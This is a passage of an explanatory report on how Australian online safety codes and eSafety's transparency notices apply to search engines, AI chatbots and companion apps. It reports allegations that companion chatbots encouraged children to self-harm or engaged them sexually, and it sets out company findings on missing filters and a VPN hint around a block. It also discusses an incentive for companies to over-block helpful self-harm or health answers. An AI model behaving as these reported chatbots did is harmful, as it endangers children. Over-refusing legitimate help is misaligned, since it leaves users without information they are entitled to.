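6. **Reply to the user and keep records.** The company should have acknowledged the report promptly when it arrived. It must now tell the user the outcome, and keep a record of what it did for at least two years after the end of that calendar year.

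The company does not have to tell eSafety that its filter failed. The duty to notify covers changes to features that increase the risk, which a tighter filter would not normally do. eSafety might therefore learn of the failure only from a user's complaint or from a compliance report it demanded.

If staff had found the weakness before any user exploited it, the company would have no accounts to close or galleries to clear. It would still have to repair the filter promptly, because that duty applies after any review or test.

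## What must search engines do now that they generate answers?

Search engines follow two industry codes instead of eSafety's standard for AI services. Under both codes, an AI-written answer counts as a search result, so most duties about links also apply to the text and images that a search engine generates. These duties are less strict than those on a high-impact image generator. Both codes are binding now, but the September draft of the duty of care would replace them.

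### How AI held up the first code

eSafety asked industry for a search code in April 2022, and the associations submitted a draft for registration on 31 March 2023. By the time eSafety had to decide, Microsoft and Google had announced that they would build generative AI into their search engines. The draft did not deal with this, so on 31 May eSafety reserved its decision, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Summary of Reasons* (2023).

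The associations got four weeks to revise the draft, according to iTnews' *eSafety rejects two sectors' commitments to reduce illegal and harmful content*. They sent a new version in July and another in August after more comments from eSafety. The eSafety Commissioner added the code to the *Register of industry codes and industry standards for online safety* on 12 September 2023, and the code took effect six months later.

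In eSafety's *Search engine code gets green light with new AI protections*, Commissioner Inman Grant said the earlier draft was "clearly no longer fit for purpose" and praised the industry for trying again. The industry associations rewrote it in about three months, which is quick for binding rules on a new product. But they had a strong reason to cooperate, because eSafety could otherwise have written a standard itself.

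### Links and generated answers

The revised code, the eSafety Commissioner's *Schedule 6* (2023), covers class 1A and 1B material. Its definition of "search results" includes links, thumbnails, maps, "longer form" answers, and any images and video that AI generates for those answers. Some duties apply to all of these, while others make sense only for links or only for generated material.

| Subject | Links and rankings | Text and images the engine generates |
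|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | Delist or block results containing known material | Take appropriate steps to ensure that AI features do not return any, known or new |
| Other class 1A material, such as terrorist manifestos | Test and adjust algorithms to make it harder to find | The same duty, using tools such as classifiers and adversarial testing |
| Class 1B material, such as drug recipes | Improve algorithms to make it less accessible; non-binding guidance suggests ranking it as low quality | Reduce the risk that it appears in answers and summaries |
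| Legal orders to remove class 1A material | Delist the link and any cached copy | No specific duty |
| Information for users | Explain how the engine finds, presents and personalises results | Make clear when users are interacting with AI, and explain how the AI features protect them |

A search engine can delist a link, which removes the page from everyone's results. A generated answer has no web address to delist and may be different next time, so the engine has to change the model or its filters instead.

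The code is weaker than the standard for high-impact AI services. A company that builds an image generator into its search engine must tell users that they are dealing with AI, but it does not have the marking and scanning duties that would apply to the same generator on a separate website. The code required an initial risk review to consider the datasets behind AI features, but it did not require anyone to scan those datasets.

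### What the age-restricted code adds

The second code, the eSafety Commissioner's *Schedule 3* (2025), covers pornography, high-impact violence and self-harm material. It took effect on 27 December 2025, but search engines had until 27 June 2026 to start checking the ages of signed-in users. That duty applies "where technically feasible and reasonably practicable".

What a search engine must do depends on what it knows about the user:

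- If its age checks indicate that a signed-in user is probably a child, it must apply its safest settings by default. These must filter out any pornography and high-impact violence that it detects.
- If it has not checked a user's age, it must blur images of pornography and high-impact violence by default. This includes everyone who is signed out, because the code does not require age checks for people without accounts.
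- If its checks indicate that a signed-in user is an adult, it does not have to blur or filter anything by default, but it must offer both options.

Some protections apply to everyone. For example, search engines must keep pornography and violence from appearing in response to innocent queries and must not suggest sexually explicit or violent searches. They must also offer parental controls. If they know with reasonable certainty that a signed-in user is a child, they must take appropriate steps not to show the child advertisements for any of the three kinds of material.

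Google lets users prove their age with government ID, a selfie or credit card details, as Information Age's *Search engine age checking rules begin in Australia* reports. (How accurate such checks are is a separate matter.)

Accounts differ on how a signed-out adult can get past the blur. Braddish reported in *Porn changes Australia* that adults could click through. Digital Rights Watch's *The 'Internet Search Engine Services Online Safety Code' Explainer* (2026) says users must sign in to see the flagged results and prove they are over 18 before turning off the safe setting. The eSafety Commissioner's *Age restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026) also says results are blurred until the user signs in and confirms being 18 or older.

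The code requires only "default blurring" and does not specify what should lift it. A search engine that let signed-out users click through could reasonably argue that it complied, though it would depart from the regulator's public advice. Digital Rights Watch also dates the age checks to December 2025, six months before the code required them.

The code applies to AI summaries because they are search results. For a signed-in child, the filter must therefore catch explicit text in a summary as well as explicit pictures. For a signed-out user, the engine must at least blur images, but the code sets no minimum for text, so a sexually explicit paragraph could stay readable. The engine would still have a general duty to reduce the risk to children.

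Before launching a feature that is likely to significantly increase the risk to children, a search engine must review that risk and take reasonable steps to reduce it. It must also explain how it protects children from pornography and violence in its AI answers, but this duty does not cover self-harm.

### One query about self-harm

Suppose three people search for "I want to hurt myself". One is a 15-year-old whose account the search engine has correctly identified as a child's, another is a signed-in adult who has passed an age check, and the third is signed out. The code requires roughly the following:

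| User | Links and the rest of the page | AI answer, if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Signed-in 15-year-old | A prominent helpline and links to free support suitable for children; reliable sources favoured over self-harm material; pornography and high-impact violence filtered out; no advertisements for self-harm material | Reliable sources favoured over self-harm material; pornography and high-impact violence filtered out |
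| Signed-in adult | The same helpline, support links and preference for reliable sources; no default filter | The same preference for reliable sources; no default filter |
| Signed-out user | The same helpline, support links and preference for reliable sources; images of pornography and high-impact violence blurred | The same preference for reliable sources; any such images blurred |

The results are similar because the children's filter does not have to cover self-harm material. The search engine must have a policy for reducing children's exposure to this material, but a page that encourages self-harm could still appear further down the 15-year-old's results. A child who signs out, or whom the age check mistakes for an adult, still sees the helpline.

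The code is less clear about what the AI answer itself should contain. The helpline must be prominent in the search results, but it does not have to be inside the answer. A panel above the answer would probably be enough, but one that users reach only after scrolling past a long answer probably would not.

The duty to favour reliable sources is also easier to apply to a list of pages than to a paragraph written by a model. An engine could limit the sources its model draws on, but the model might still add something from its training.

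If the user asks for a method, the helpline must still appear. The duty to favour reliable sources is less certain to apply, because it concerns unintentional exposure and this user is looking for the material. The 2023 code may apply instead, because the eSafety Commissioner lists suicide among the subjects of extreme violence material, a type of class 1A material that can include instructions. Search engines must make class 1A material harder to find, including for adults.

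A search engine does not have to show a helpline for queries about eating disorders until it has found a suitable organisation willing to be its partner.

### The Senate inquiry

On 27 August 2025 the Senate referred the search code and the under-16 social media rule to its Environment and Communications References Committee. The committee received 101 submissions and about 3,400 similar letters that appeared to come from a campaign, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction*.

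Much of the evidence described in the Parliament of Australia's *Issues regarding the implementation of age assurance measures* concerned privacy. Digital Rights Watch argued that age checks would give some of the world's most intrusive companies even more personal data. The Alannah & Madeline Foundation, a children's charity, preferred to give everyone the safest settings and check only people who asked for adult material. Under its proposal, a child searching for homework help would not face an age check, whereas the code requires checks for account holders whatever they search for. The age-checking industry replied that independent firms could confirm a person's age without telling the search engine who the person was.

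Critics also doubted that the code would work, since a child can sign out. Away From Keyboard, which also gave evidence, said that private browsing would remain "largely unfiltered". DIGI, the industry association that led the drafting, pointed to the default blurring and the protections for all users. DIGI was right about what the code requires, but Yahoo's evidence shows that a default does little to stop a determined child. Yahoo said it turned on safe search for everyone, signed in or not, but users could change the setting manually.

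The Australian Human Rights Commission feared that filters would block sexual health information, especially for young LGBTQIA+ people, and asked for explicit safeguards. The code requires search engines to improve how well their safety tools judge context, but does not specifically protect health information. The Commission also objected that the code gave users no way to challenge a wrong age decision. In December 2025, after the inquiry, eSafety published guidance saying services should offer a review with human oversight. This addresses much of the objection, but the guidance is not binding.

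The other main objection was that industry had written its own rules. Rys Farthing, a child rights policy expert, told the committee that this does not necessarily produce the strongest safety or privacy protections. DIGI replied that the Commissioner oversees and enforces the codes, and that companies must explain to her why their measures are appropriate.

The history of the 2023 code partly supports DIGI's position, since eSafety made the industry rewrite a weak draft. But the reporting DIGI described has not begun under the newer code, because no search engine has to submit a compliance report until at least 27 December 2026.

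The committee concluded that many of the concerns about age checks remained unresolved. It said that checks on search engines would start in a month, although its own introduction gave the correct deadline of June 2026. Parliament of Australia's *Complementary and alternate approaches to online safety* contains its four recommendations:

- delay the social media minimum age until 10 June 2026
- legislate a digital duty of care
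- ban platforms from exploiting children's data, and protect young people from targeted advertising and algorithms
- run an education program about the social media restriction and online safety

None of these proposals would have changed the search code. The minimum age was already in force when the Australian Government (2026) noted the proposed delay. The government agreed to the duty of care, which it had first announced in 2024, and agreed in principle to the other two proposals.

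### Where a search engine ends and a chatbot begins

Under both codes, a search engine is a service that indexes or ranks material from the web, has the main purpose of letting people search its index, and returns results. An AI feature falls under the search codes if it is part of both the search function and the page where people use it. It also matters whether the feature exists to produce search results. Common products might fall on either side of the line:

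- An AI summary above a list of links falls under the search codes.
- A chat tab on the search page probably does too, if it answers questions from the web. If the tab also draws pictures on request, that function looks less like search and may fall under the rules for designated internet services.
- A chatbot in its own app is a designated internet service, even if it uses the same model as the search engine and often looks things up online.
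- An "answer engine" that replies to every question in prose is probably a search engine if it mainly searches its own index. The answer is less clear if it buys results from another company, because the definition refers to "the service's index".

A chatbot that can search the web can have more duties than a search engine that generates answers. The eSafety Commissioner's *Schedule 6* (2025), the age-restricted code for designated internet services, sets out one set of measures for material that a high-impact AI service generates and another that also applies if the service provides access to existing pornography or self-harm material. A chatbot that displays such images from the web could therefore have to follow both sets, though it is unclear whether only linking to them would count as providing access.

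These differences give companies a reason to build a chatbot into a search page instead of offering it separately. A search engine can show a signed-out user an AI answer about self-harm without checking the user's age, while a standalone chatbot in the highest risk tier must check before it generates self-harm material.

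## What must chatbots and image generators do to protect children from age-restricted material?

If a chatbot or image generator has a high risk of showing children pornography or other age-restricted material, it must check a user's age before producing that material. A service with a moderate risk can block the material for everyone instead.

These duties come from the Age-Restricted Material Codes, mostly the one for designated internet services, a category that includes standalone chatbots and image generators. That code took effect on 9 March 2026. Until 9 September, a company with reasonable grounds for not complying could avoid a breach by satisfying eSafety that it was working towards compliance. The code now applies in full. Under the September draft of the duty of care, the code would end 12 months after royal assent.

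### The material that counts

All nine codes share a set of definitions, in the eSafety Commissioner's *Consolidated Industry Codes of Practice for the Online Industry* (2025). Five kinds of material matter for generative AI:

| Kind of material | What it includes | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Online pornography | Actual or realistically simulated sex, high-impact nudity, some fetish material | Mainly images and video |
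| High-impact sexually explicit material | Descriptions of sexual activity "in a high impact manner" | Mainly text and speech |
| Self-harm material | Encouragement of, or instructions for, suicide, self-injury or eating disorders | Any |
| High-impact violence material | Shocking, gratuitous or exploitative violence or gore that is real or looks real | Images and video only |
| Violence instruction material | Encouragement of, or instructions for, killing or seriously injuring someone | Any |

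The definition of high-impact violence covers only images, so a chatbot's horror story falls outside it, even if the story is gory enough for an R18+ rating. An image generator's realistic picture of a murder from the same story falls within it, but a cartoon version probably doesn't because it does not look real.

For sexual material, chatbots face a stricter rule than most websites. A high-risk chatbot that writes erotica has to check users' ages, but a website that publishes the same story without pictures generally does not, because the rules cover written descriptions of sex only when AI generates them. The distinction has some logic, as eSafety points out that the classification scheme treats interactivity as something that can increase a work's impact.

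### How a film rating applies to a conversation

The classification scheme has separate rules for films, computer games and publications. A "publication" is essentially a book, magazine or newspaper, so a chatbot's reply is not one. The reply belongs to a residual group of material, which is assessed under the codes as if it were a film. The same erotic paragraph could therefore be subject to different tests in a novel and in a chatbot's reply.

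Film classification is an awkward fit for chatbots because the person rating a film can watch all of it first, while a chatbot must assess a conversation that is still going on.

Each company develops its own process for classifying material, "informed by" the official one, and does not have to send anything to the official classifiers. It can use automatic flags for large volumes. One chatbot might allow a sex scene that fades to black but flag one that continues in detail, while another might stop the scene earlier. Under the shared terms published by the eSafety Commissioner, a company does not breach a code merely because it categorises something differently from eSafety or misses an item.

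For self-harm, the test is whether the text encourages, promotes or gives instructions. A list of the warning signs of anorexia does none of these, but a plan for hiding skipped meals from one's parents does. (Some suicide instructions are serious enough to be class 1 material, which the rules on unlawful material cover for adults too.)

### Assessing the risk

A high-impact generative AI service must assess its risk separately for each of the five kinds of material. A high risk puts the service in Tier 1, a moderate risk in Tier 2 and a low risk in Tier 3. Existing services had until 9 September 2026 to finish their first assessment.

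The risk is that children in Australia, meaning anyone under 18, will generate the material on the service. It therefore depends on the audience as well as the model. An image generator sold to film studios could have a lower risk rating than a free app that uses the same model and is popular with teenagers.

As with unlawful material, skilled staff must follow a written method for the assessment. The code published by the eSafety Commissioner lists what they must consider where relevant, including the service's purpose and terms, the likely ages and number of its users, expected changes, and any safeguards already in place. A service built mainly to generate one kind of material is automatically in Tier 1 for that kind but must still assess the other four.

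A high-impact service in Tier 3 has no duties. Oddly, AI services outside the high-impact category, which follow the rules for ordinary websites, do have a duty in Tier 3. They must tell eSafety about changes that significantly affect the risk of children generating pornography or self-harm material.

### Blocking the material or checking ages

A Tier 1 service must check ages and keep children away from the material "where technically feasible and reasonably practicable". A button saying "I am over 18" is not enough. The service can check everyone at login, or wait until someone asks for restricted material. In its guidance, eSafety favours checks at login for services that exist mainly to provide such material, and allows narrower checks where a service can reliably separate it from everything else. The company must also keep testing whether its checks work.

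A Tier 2 service can do the same or take three steps instead:

- use systems that prevent the service from generating the material
- regularly review and test its models for the risk of generating it
- promptly adjust the models and add safeguards afterwards

The allowance for companies that adapt another developer's model applies here too.

The code does not offer Tier 1 services the blocking option directly. But safeguards count in the risk assessment, so a company can move its service down to Tier 2, where blocking is an option, by adding filters that lower the risk enough. If the filters make the risk immaterial, the service leaves the high-impact category.

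A company can also choose differently for each kind of material. It might block self-harm instructions for everyone but offer explicit stories to adults who have passed an age check. This seems sensible for many services, since few adults have a legitimate use for encouragement to hurt themselves.

The code does not require model distribution platforms to check ages or block age-restricted material. It also exempts them from risk assessment, a point eSafety's guidance left unclear. They must have terms requiring customers to follow Australian content law, a way to enforce those terms, and a contact point for users. As with unlawful material, these lighter requirements apply even if visitors can run models on the site. The code therefore would not require an age check before a 15-year-old generated pornography there, while an ordinary image generator using the same model would have to check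 ages or block the images.

### The duties on three chatbots

The table below compares three standalone services. The general assistant bans all five kinds of material, but its filters sometimes fail, so it is in Tier 2 for each. The companion chatbot is popular with teenagers and its conversations often become explicit, so it is in Tier 1 for explicit text and Tier 2 for self-harm. The adult roleplay service exists mainly to write explicit scenes, so it is automatically in Tier 1 for those. For simplicity, the companion and roleplay services are assumed to be low-risk for everything else.

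| Duty | General assistant | Companion chatbot | Adult roleplay service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | All five kinds of material | All five | The four kinds other than explicit text |
| Block or check age | Either | Must check before explicit text; either for self-harm | Must check before explicit text |
| Testing | Test the model if it blocks, or the age checks if it uses them | Test the age checks, and the model if it blocks self-harm | Test the age checks |
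| Terms of use | State and enforce what users may generate | The same | The same |
| Tools for reporting material | Yes | Yes, and within the chat interface for explicit text | Yes, within the chat interface |
| Crisis support contacts | Not required | On a page or other location for safety information | The same as the companion |
| Complaints about the company's compliance | No specific tool required | Must provide a tool and refer serious unresolved complaints to eSafety | The same as the companion |
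| Staff | Enough qualified people to oversee safety | The same, plus consultation with safety groups, academics and governments | The same as the companion |
| Public information | Explain how it reduces the risk to children | The same | The same |
| New features | Tell eSafety about significant changes in risk; reassess if the tier would rise | The same, and consider safeguards before a change that would make explicit text much riskier | The same as the companion |
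| Compliance report | If eSafety asks | If eSafety asks | If eSafety asks |

The rule on crisis contacts is weak. A service must list counselling services only if it is in Tier 1 for at least one type of material, and it can put these contacts on a separate safety page. The roleplay service therefore has to list them and the general assistant does not, even though the assistant may have many more conversations about suicide. A search engine must show a helpline when someone searches for self-harm material, but the code for chatbots does not require them to offer one during a conversation, though many assistants may do so anyway.

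New features can change a service's duties. If the general assistant adds an adult mode that writes explicit stories, and this raises its risk from moderate to high, it must reassess its risk and start checking ages for that material. The code sets no deadline for the reassessment, but a company gains little by delaying it, because under the shared terms a service's tier depends on objective criteria, whatever tier the company has assigned.

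### What eSafety changed before registration

The industry associations submitted their first drafts in February and March 2025. According to the eSafety Commissioner's *Overview of the Phase 2 Industry Codes* (2025), Commissioner Inman Grant told them on 20 April that, in her preliminary view, the drafts did not provide appropriate community safeguards. The associations had until 20 May to revise them.

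The revised drafts still did not apply their companion chatbot measures to companions built into social media or messaging services, so a company could have avoided the measures by putting the same companion inside a social network. eSafety raised this with the associations in June as one of its main concerns, and registered the six remaining codes on 9 September.

The eSafety Commissioner's *Schedule 4* (2025), the registered version for social media, requires a network with a companion feature to assess the same five kinds of material. eSafety's guidance describes the same choice between blocking and age checks for Tier 2 features on social media and messaging services. If a change would move a social network's companion into a higher tier, the network must reassess it within six months of the change taking effect.

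The extension does not cover a general assistant inside a messaging app, even one with poor filters, because the shared terms distinguish companion chatbots from assistants that complete tasks or provide facts.

Inman Grant gave her reasons for acting in the eSafety Commissioner's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*. She cited anecdotal reports of children as young as 10 talking to AI companions for up to five hours a day, sometimes sexually, and allegations that chatbots had encouraged children to harm themselves. She also noted that many of the apps were free and advertised on mainstream services.

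This was weak evidence of how common the problem was. The same statement cited a survey finding that one in three young people first encountered pornography before the age of 13, but that figure covered pornography in general, and eSafety attributed much of the accidental exposure to search engines. Still, it was reasonable to act before better figures existed, because the possible harm was severe and most of the duties scale with risk.

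### What AI companies have changed

eSafety's main public documents on the codes say little about how AI companies responded. The announcement of the March 2026 start date, the eSafety Commissioner's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*, explains what companion chatbots must do but does not name an AI company that had added age checks or new filters. Nor does a fact sheet, the eSafety Commissioner's *Age-Restricted Material Codes*, although it puts AI chatbots first among eSafety's priorities for enforcing the codes in 2026. Neither document is evidence that companies did nothing, but they leave open which services chose to block and which chose to check ages.

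Companies' own websites should make this clearer, because services in Tiers 1 and 2 must publish what they do to reduce the risk to children. But they do not have to publish their tier or say which changes they made for Australia. A worldwide change to a chatbot's teenage accounts might satisfy the code even if the company made it for other reasons.

Compliance reports will take longer, since no AI service has to submit one under this code until 9 March 2027, and eSafety can ask for only one every 12 months. If royal assent comes in mid-December 2026 and the draft's timetable does not change, the code would end after one round of reports. The industry associations' first review of the code, due after two years, would then come too late to improve it.

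### Would chatbots refuse to give sexual health or crisis advice?

The definitions allow many helpful answers. A chatbot can explain contraception to a 14-year-old, because this is not a high-impact description of sex. It can also talk to a suicidal teenager about how they feel and where to get help. The shared terms require companies to be able to show that their measures are reasonable, taking into account freedom of expression and the rights and best interests of children.

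The danger is that companies have an incentive to block too much. If a chatbot gives a child instructions for self-harm, that could contribute to a finding that its safeguards are inadequate, but refusing every question about self-harm breaches no specific duty. Refusing them all also costs a company less than working out which ones are harmful. A useful answer to a parent who asks how teenagers hide eating disorders contains much the same facts as a guide to hiding one, so a cautious company might block both.

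eSafety's guidance tells companies to avoid unreasonable over-blocking, but it is not binding and the passage is about age checks. The objection is therefore fair as a prediction about companies, though the code does not require them to behave this way. A duty to show crisis contacts during conversations about self-harm would have helped, since even a chatbot that refused to discuss the subject would then have to direct the user to someone who could.

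### What do adults give up?

The eSafety Commissioner says adults "will continue to have full access to legal adult content" under the codes. The codes allow this access but don't require companies to provide it, and some products may not. A company whose general assistant earns little from explicit material may find it easier to block the material for everyone than to run age checks.

Adults who use a restricted service may have to prove their age, but the codes don't require companies to verify anyone's real identity. eSafety thinks a service that accepts only government ID would probably fail the fairness test. Companies must also consider whether the effect on privacy is proportionate, and eSafety does not expect them to keep personal information from individual checks to prove compliance. These protections reduce the data collected, but a check still creates some risk when the account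 also contains a record of someone's sexual fantasies.

The contents of conversations have less protection. Under the shared terms, companies need not monitor private communications "between end-users", and an end-user is a natural person. A conversation with a chatbot has only one end-user, so this exemption does not cover it. Blocking age-restricted material may spare adults age checks, but it usually requires software to examine their prompts or the chatbot's replies.

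### Are the tiers too vague?

The code does not define "high", "moderate" or "low" risk, and it does not set weights for the factors a company must consider. *Phase 2 Online Safety Codes*, a guide by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, contrasts this judgement about "reasonable" steps with the clear prohibitions in the earlier rules on unlawful material. This slightly overstates the difference, since the earlier rules also rely on words like "appropriate", but the code does leave companies unsure which risk tier applies to them.

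The shared terms make the problem worse by describing the tiers as relative. A Tier 1 service is riskier than others in the same section of the industry, which for designated internet services includes most of the world's websites. Most chatbots are high-risk compared with a plumber's home page but not compared with a pornography site.

Another weakness is that a company can treat a factor as irrelevant if the necessary information "is not available for the service". A company that has never measured how many children use its chatbot might leave that number out, while a competitor that has measured it must include it. Companies should not benefit from failing to collect this information, though the loophole is limited because they must still consider the likely ages of their users.

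Companies are advised to choose the higher tier in borderline cases, and eSafety can demand their reasons for a rating. Both measures make an implausibly low rating harder to defend, but an honest company cannot tell from them in advance where moderate risk ends and high risk begins. The boundary matters because a moderate-risk company can avoid age checks by blocking the material, while a high-risk company must check ages or make its service safer.

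## How does eSafety find out what AI companies do?

eSafety mostly finds out by asking the companies. It can order them to answer detailed questions about their safety measures, and those that don't answer face penalties. In October 2025 it sent such orders to four providers of AI companion chatbots, and in March 2026 it published what they told it.

This power rests on the Basic Online Safety Expectations, the communications minister's statement of what online services should do, which still applies for now.

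### What the Expectations ask of AI services

Paul Fletcher, then the minister, signed the Australian Government's *Online Safety (Basic Online Safety Expectations) Determination 2022* three days before the Online Safety Act took effect. *Enhancing online expectations* (2024), a University of Technology Sydney commentary, explains that the determination has core expectations, additional expectations and examples of "reasonable steps" that would meet them. The central expectation is that providers take reasonable steps to make their services safe to use.

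At the end of May 2024 his successor, Michelle Rowland, added section 8A, on generative AI, through the Australian Government's *Online Safety (Basic Online Safety Expectations) Amendment Determination 2024* (2024). It applies to any service that "uses or enables the use of" generative AI, and it contains two expectations:

- The provider will take reasonable steps to "consider end-user safety and incorporate safety measures" when it designs, introduces and maintains its AI features.
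- The provider will take reasonable steps to "proactively minimise the extent to which" people can use those features to produce material, or facilitate activity, "that is unlawful or harmful".

The section's examples of reasonable steps are assessing risks from design to after launch, explaining the AI and its risks to users, keeping unlawful or harmful material out of training data, and blocking prompts that would generate such material. The last two apply only "to the extent reasonably practicable".

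These expectations are broader than the codes and standards because they have no high-impact threshold and do not tie "harmful" to the classification scheme. eSafety could therefore ask a companion app how it handles a child's emotional dependence, even if the app never produces anything sexual or violent. Under the 2024 amendment, providers are also expected to make children's best interests a primary consideration in any service that children are likely to use. An adults-only rule in the terms of service does not exempt an app from this expectation.

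Companies must answer eSafety's questions, even though no court can penalise them merely for falling short of an expectation. For example, a company with no safety staff would not face a penalty under the Expectations alone, but it would have to disclose this if eSafety asked.

### How a reporting notice works

eSafety can order a one-off report or a series of regular ones, according to eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices*. The four companion companies each received a one-off notice on 16 October 2025. It asked about the period from 1 July to 30 September, which had already ended, so the companies could not improve their practices before describing them. The questions were specific. For example, each company had to list the AI models behind its service and the tools that checked each model's inputs and outputs.

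Sources differ on the maximum penalty for not answering. Digital Watch's *Australia demands answers from AI chatbot providers over child safety* puts it at A$825,000 a day. The lawyers Gordon and Levitan (2025), in *eSafety Commissioner issues notices to 4 AI companies*, put it at A$49.5 million, which equals 60 days at the daily rate. The daily figure is probably more reliable, because eSafety mentions A$49.5 million only when discussing the codes and standards.

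After receiving the answers, eSafety consults the companies again and publishes a summary that leaves out sensitive details, such as information that could endanger the public. In this case the process took about five months.

eSafety can also send a simpler information request, for instance for the number of children and adults who use a service in Australia. The company has 30 days to reply. However, replying to a request is itself only an expectation, so this is a weaker tool than a notice.

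### What the four companies reported

The companies were Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), Glimpse.AI (which runs Nomi), Chai Research and Chub AI. eSafety chose them from the companion services most popular with Australian children, and said its choice did not imply they were worse than others. Their answers appear in eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* (2026). The first five rows below cover July to September 2025.

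| | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age checks | No robust checks; banned or suspended under-age users it found | No robust checks; took no action against under-age users | No robust checks; banned or suspended under-age users it found | No robust checks; banned or suspended under-age users it found |
| Self-harm | Directed users to help when prompts matched a list of terms | Did not direct users to help, according to eSafety, though Chai's own answers conflict with this | Did not look for self-harm in prompts or direct users to help | Did not direct users to help |
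| Sexual content | Filtered prompts and outputs, more strictly for under-18s | Let users turn adult content on or off; filtered prompts on some models and outputs on those it hosted | Let users turn adult content on or off; no filters on prompts or outputs | Did not check prompts for pornography on half its models |
| Child abuse material | Filtered prompts and outputs, but did not suspend users for prompts seeking new material | Refused flagged prompts, but did not warn users that the material was criminal | Relied on blocked keywords to stop new material, on 56% of its models; checked no outputs; reported abuse images found in prompts and deleted the accounts | Left prompts unchecked on a third of its models and outputs on half; suspended repeat offenders for seven days |
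| Safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | None | None dedicated to safety, out of seven employees |
| Later changes | Added age checks and ended open-ended chat for under-18s in Australia | Ended free access in Australia; began redirecting some harmful prompts | Withdrew from Australia | Told its companions to refuse child abuse material and not to encourage self-harm; promised better age checks |

All four services relied on app store ratings, users' self-declared ages, or both. Character.AI had a separate version for under-18s with stricter filters, a narrower range of characters and a notification after an hour's use. But a 14-year-old could presumably get the adult version by claiming to be 20.

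Chub AI said it had blocked explicit companions for all Australian users from July 2025. However, people in Australia who searched for some companions saw a notice that the law restricted the content in their country, followed by "Please use a VPN". A VPN makes a user appear to be somewhere else, so the company was telling users how to get around its own block.

The findings on self-harm are less clear for Chai. eSafety lists it among the three companies that did not direct users to support. Yet in the same report, Chai says it passed flagged messages to a separate model, which provided "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". eSafety does not explain the discrepancy. Perhaps it did not count a chatbot's own reply as a referral, or doubted that the replies named a real service.

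eSafety also asked whether the companies used sentiment analysis, which looks for signs in a user's messages that a conversation is turning negative. None did. Chai considered it the wrong tool for fiction, where a sad message may belong to a character and not to the person typing. Nomi said that a properly trained language model would notice distress without a separate tool. Chai's objection is reasonable, but it does not apply to a child who is plainly talking about their own life. Nomi's answer would be more convincing with test results to support it.

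### Child abuse material

The answers about child abuse material are the most serious because the standard on unlawful material already applied, including its duty to report known and new abuse material. Character.AI told eSafety that it reported known material in users' prompts to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, but not new material. It banned or suspended users when its model produced new abuse material, but not when they only asked for it.

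eSafety said in its media release that Chai and Nomi did not report this material to the authorities or to child protection organisations. The full findings are more cautious and say only that neither company "stated" that it did. A company might have made reports and failed to mention them, though this seems unlikely when the regulator had asked what action it took.

Several companies also had little control over what went into their models. Chub AI relied entirely on models that other people had adapted and shared online. It trained 56% of them further, but did not check the new training data for abuse material in most cases. The other three companies trained their models on users' past conversations. All three said they first used classifiers to detect harmful text, although Nomi's screened only for child abuse and self-harm.

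### Why the numbers are hard to compare

The companies also counted user reports that they had confirmed as breaches of their own terms. These figures are worldwide totals for the three months:

| Subject of the report | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 3,164 | 504 | No rule against it | 0 |
| Child sexual exploitation and abuse | 1,527 | 8 | 47 | 2 |
| Self-harm | 642 | 28 | No rule against it | 2 |

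Character.AI was by far the largest of the four and had clear rules for users to break, so these figures don't show that it was the most dangerous. Chub AI's terms did not mention pornography or self-harm, so it had no breaches of that kind to count. All 47 of its child abuse reports came from specialist organisations and concerned drawings.

The percentages in the findings are shares of a company's models, not of its conversations, so a company that checks five of its six models could still leave most of its conversations unchecked. Nomi's figures are all roughly multiples of one-sixth, which suggests that it had only about six models. Its main model, which presumably handled many of the chats, was among those with no check for pornographic outputs.

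eSafety's figures for Nomi also contradict each other. In one place, eSafety says that Nomi did not check outputs for self-harm on 17% of its models. The description of the accompanying chart says that it did check 17% and left 83% unchecked. The figures for pornography conflict in the same way, with either a third or two-thirds of models unchecked. One version must be the wrong way round, but the report does not show which.

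### Did the notices cause the changes?

eSafety presents the companies' later changes as a result of the process, but the dates suggest that other causes mattered too. According to its own findings, Chub AI blocked Australian users on 1 October 2025, 15 days before it received a notice. Earlier contact with eSafety may have played a part, but the notice itself cannot have done. Chai said that it had stopped offering free access "as of March 8th, 2026", the day before the Age-Restricted Material Code for chatbots took effect. It may well have been preparing for the code.

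Chai's change is also a weak way to protect children. Having to pay will keep many of them out, but a subscription doesn't verify age, so a teenager with a debit card could still sign up. Character.AI made more substantial changes, introducing age checks and removing the feature that posed the greatest risk to under-18s.

### How many children use companions?

In 2026 eSafety surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, using a sample designed to match the population. It found that 79% (about 2 million children, by eSafety's estimate) had used an AI assistant or companion at some point, but only 8% (about 200,000) had used a companion. In the four weeks before the survey, 4% had used a companion.

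Of the four companion services, Character.AI was the one most children had tried (5%), followed by Chai (1%), Chub AI (0.4%) and Nomi (0.3%). The Nomi figure represents about six children in the sample, which is too few for a reliable national estimate.

The survey also suggests that an inquiry into companion apps covers only a small part of children's companion-type use of AI. Among children who had used either kind of AI, 54% had used it for what eSafety calls "companion-type purposes", such as talking about their feelings or asking what to do in a difficult situation. That is about 43% of all the children surveyed. Only 8% had ever used a companion app, so at least four in five of the children who used AI in this way must have done so only with general assistants. The category is broad, however, and includes asking for advice about physical health, which few people would regard as companionship.

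Reports of harmful behaviour were less common. Among children who had used either kind of AI, 4% said it had shared a nude image or video with them, and 3% said it had suggested that something harmful to them was okay. Nearly half said AI had at some point made them feel something negative, but this included being confused or annoyed. 85% said it had made them feel something positive.

eSafety's March documents do not say how it recruited the children or give a margin of error. It planned to release a full report on the survey in May 2026, but publication is unconfirmed. That report was to cover the survey and not the companies' answers, so the March findings remain the main account of the inquiry.

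### How far can eSafety trust the answers?

eSafety did not test the four services or independently check what the companies told it. This matters less for some answers than for others. A company has little reason to invent a failing, so when Chub AI says that it had no safety staff and did not check its outputs, it is probably telling the truth. When a company says that it filtered every prompt, the answer shows that it claims to have a filter, but not that the filter works.

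eSafety tried to find out by asking for each tool's error rate. Chub AI had no figures, and Nomi no longer recorded the ones it used to have. Chai rated its tools' error rates as high, medium or low. Character.AI said that its methods did not produce an error rate, though it did measure how often its classifiers were right and how much they missed. eSafety published no assessment of how well any of the tools worked.

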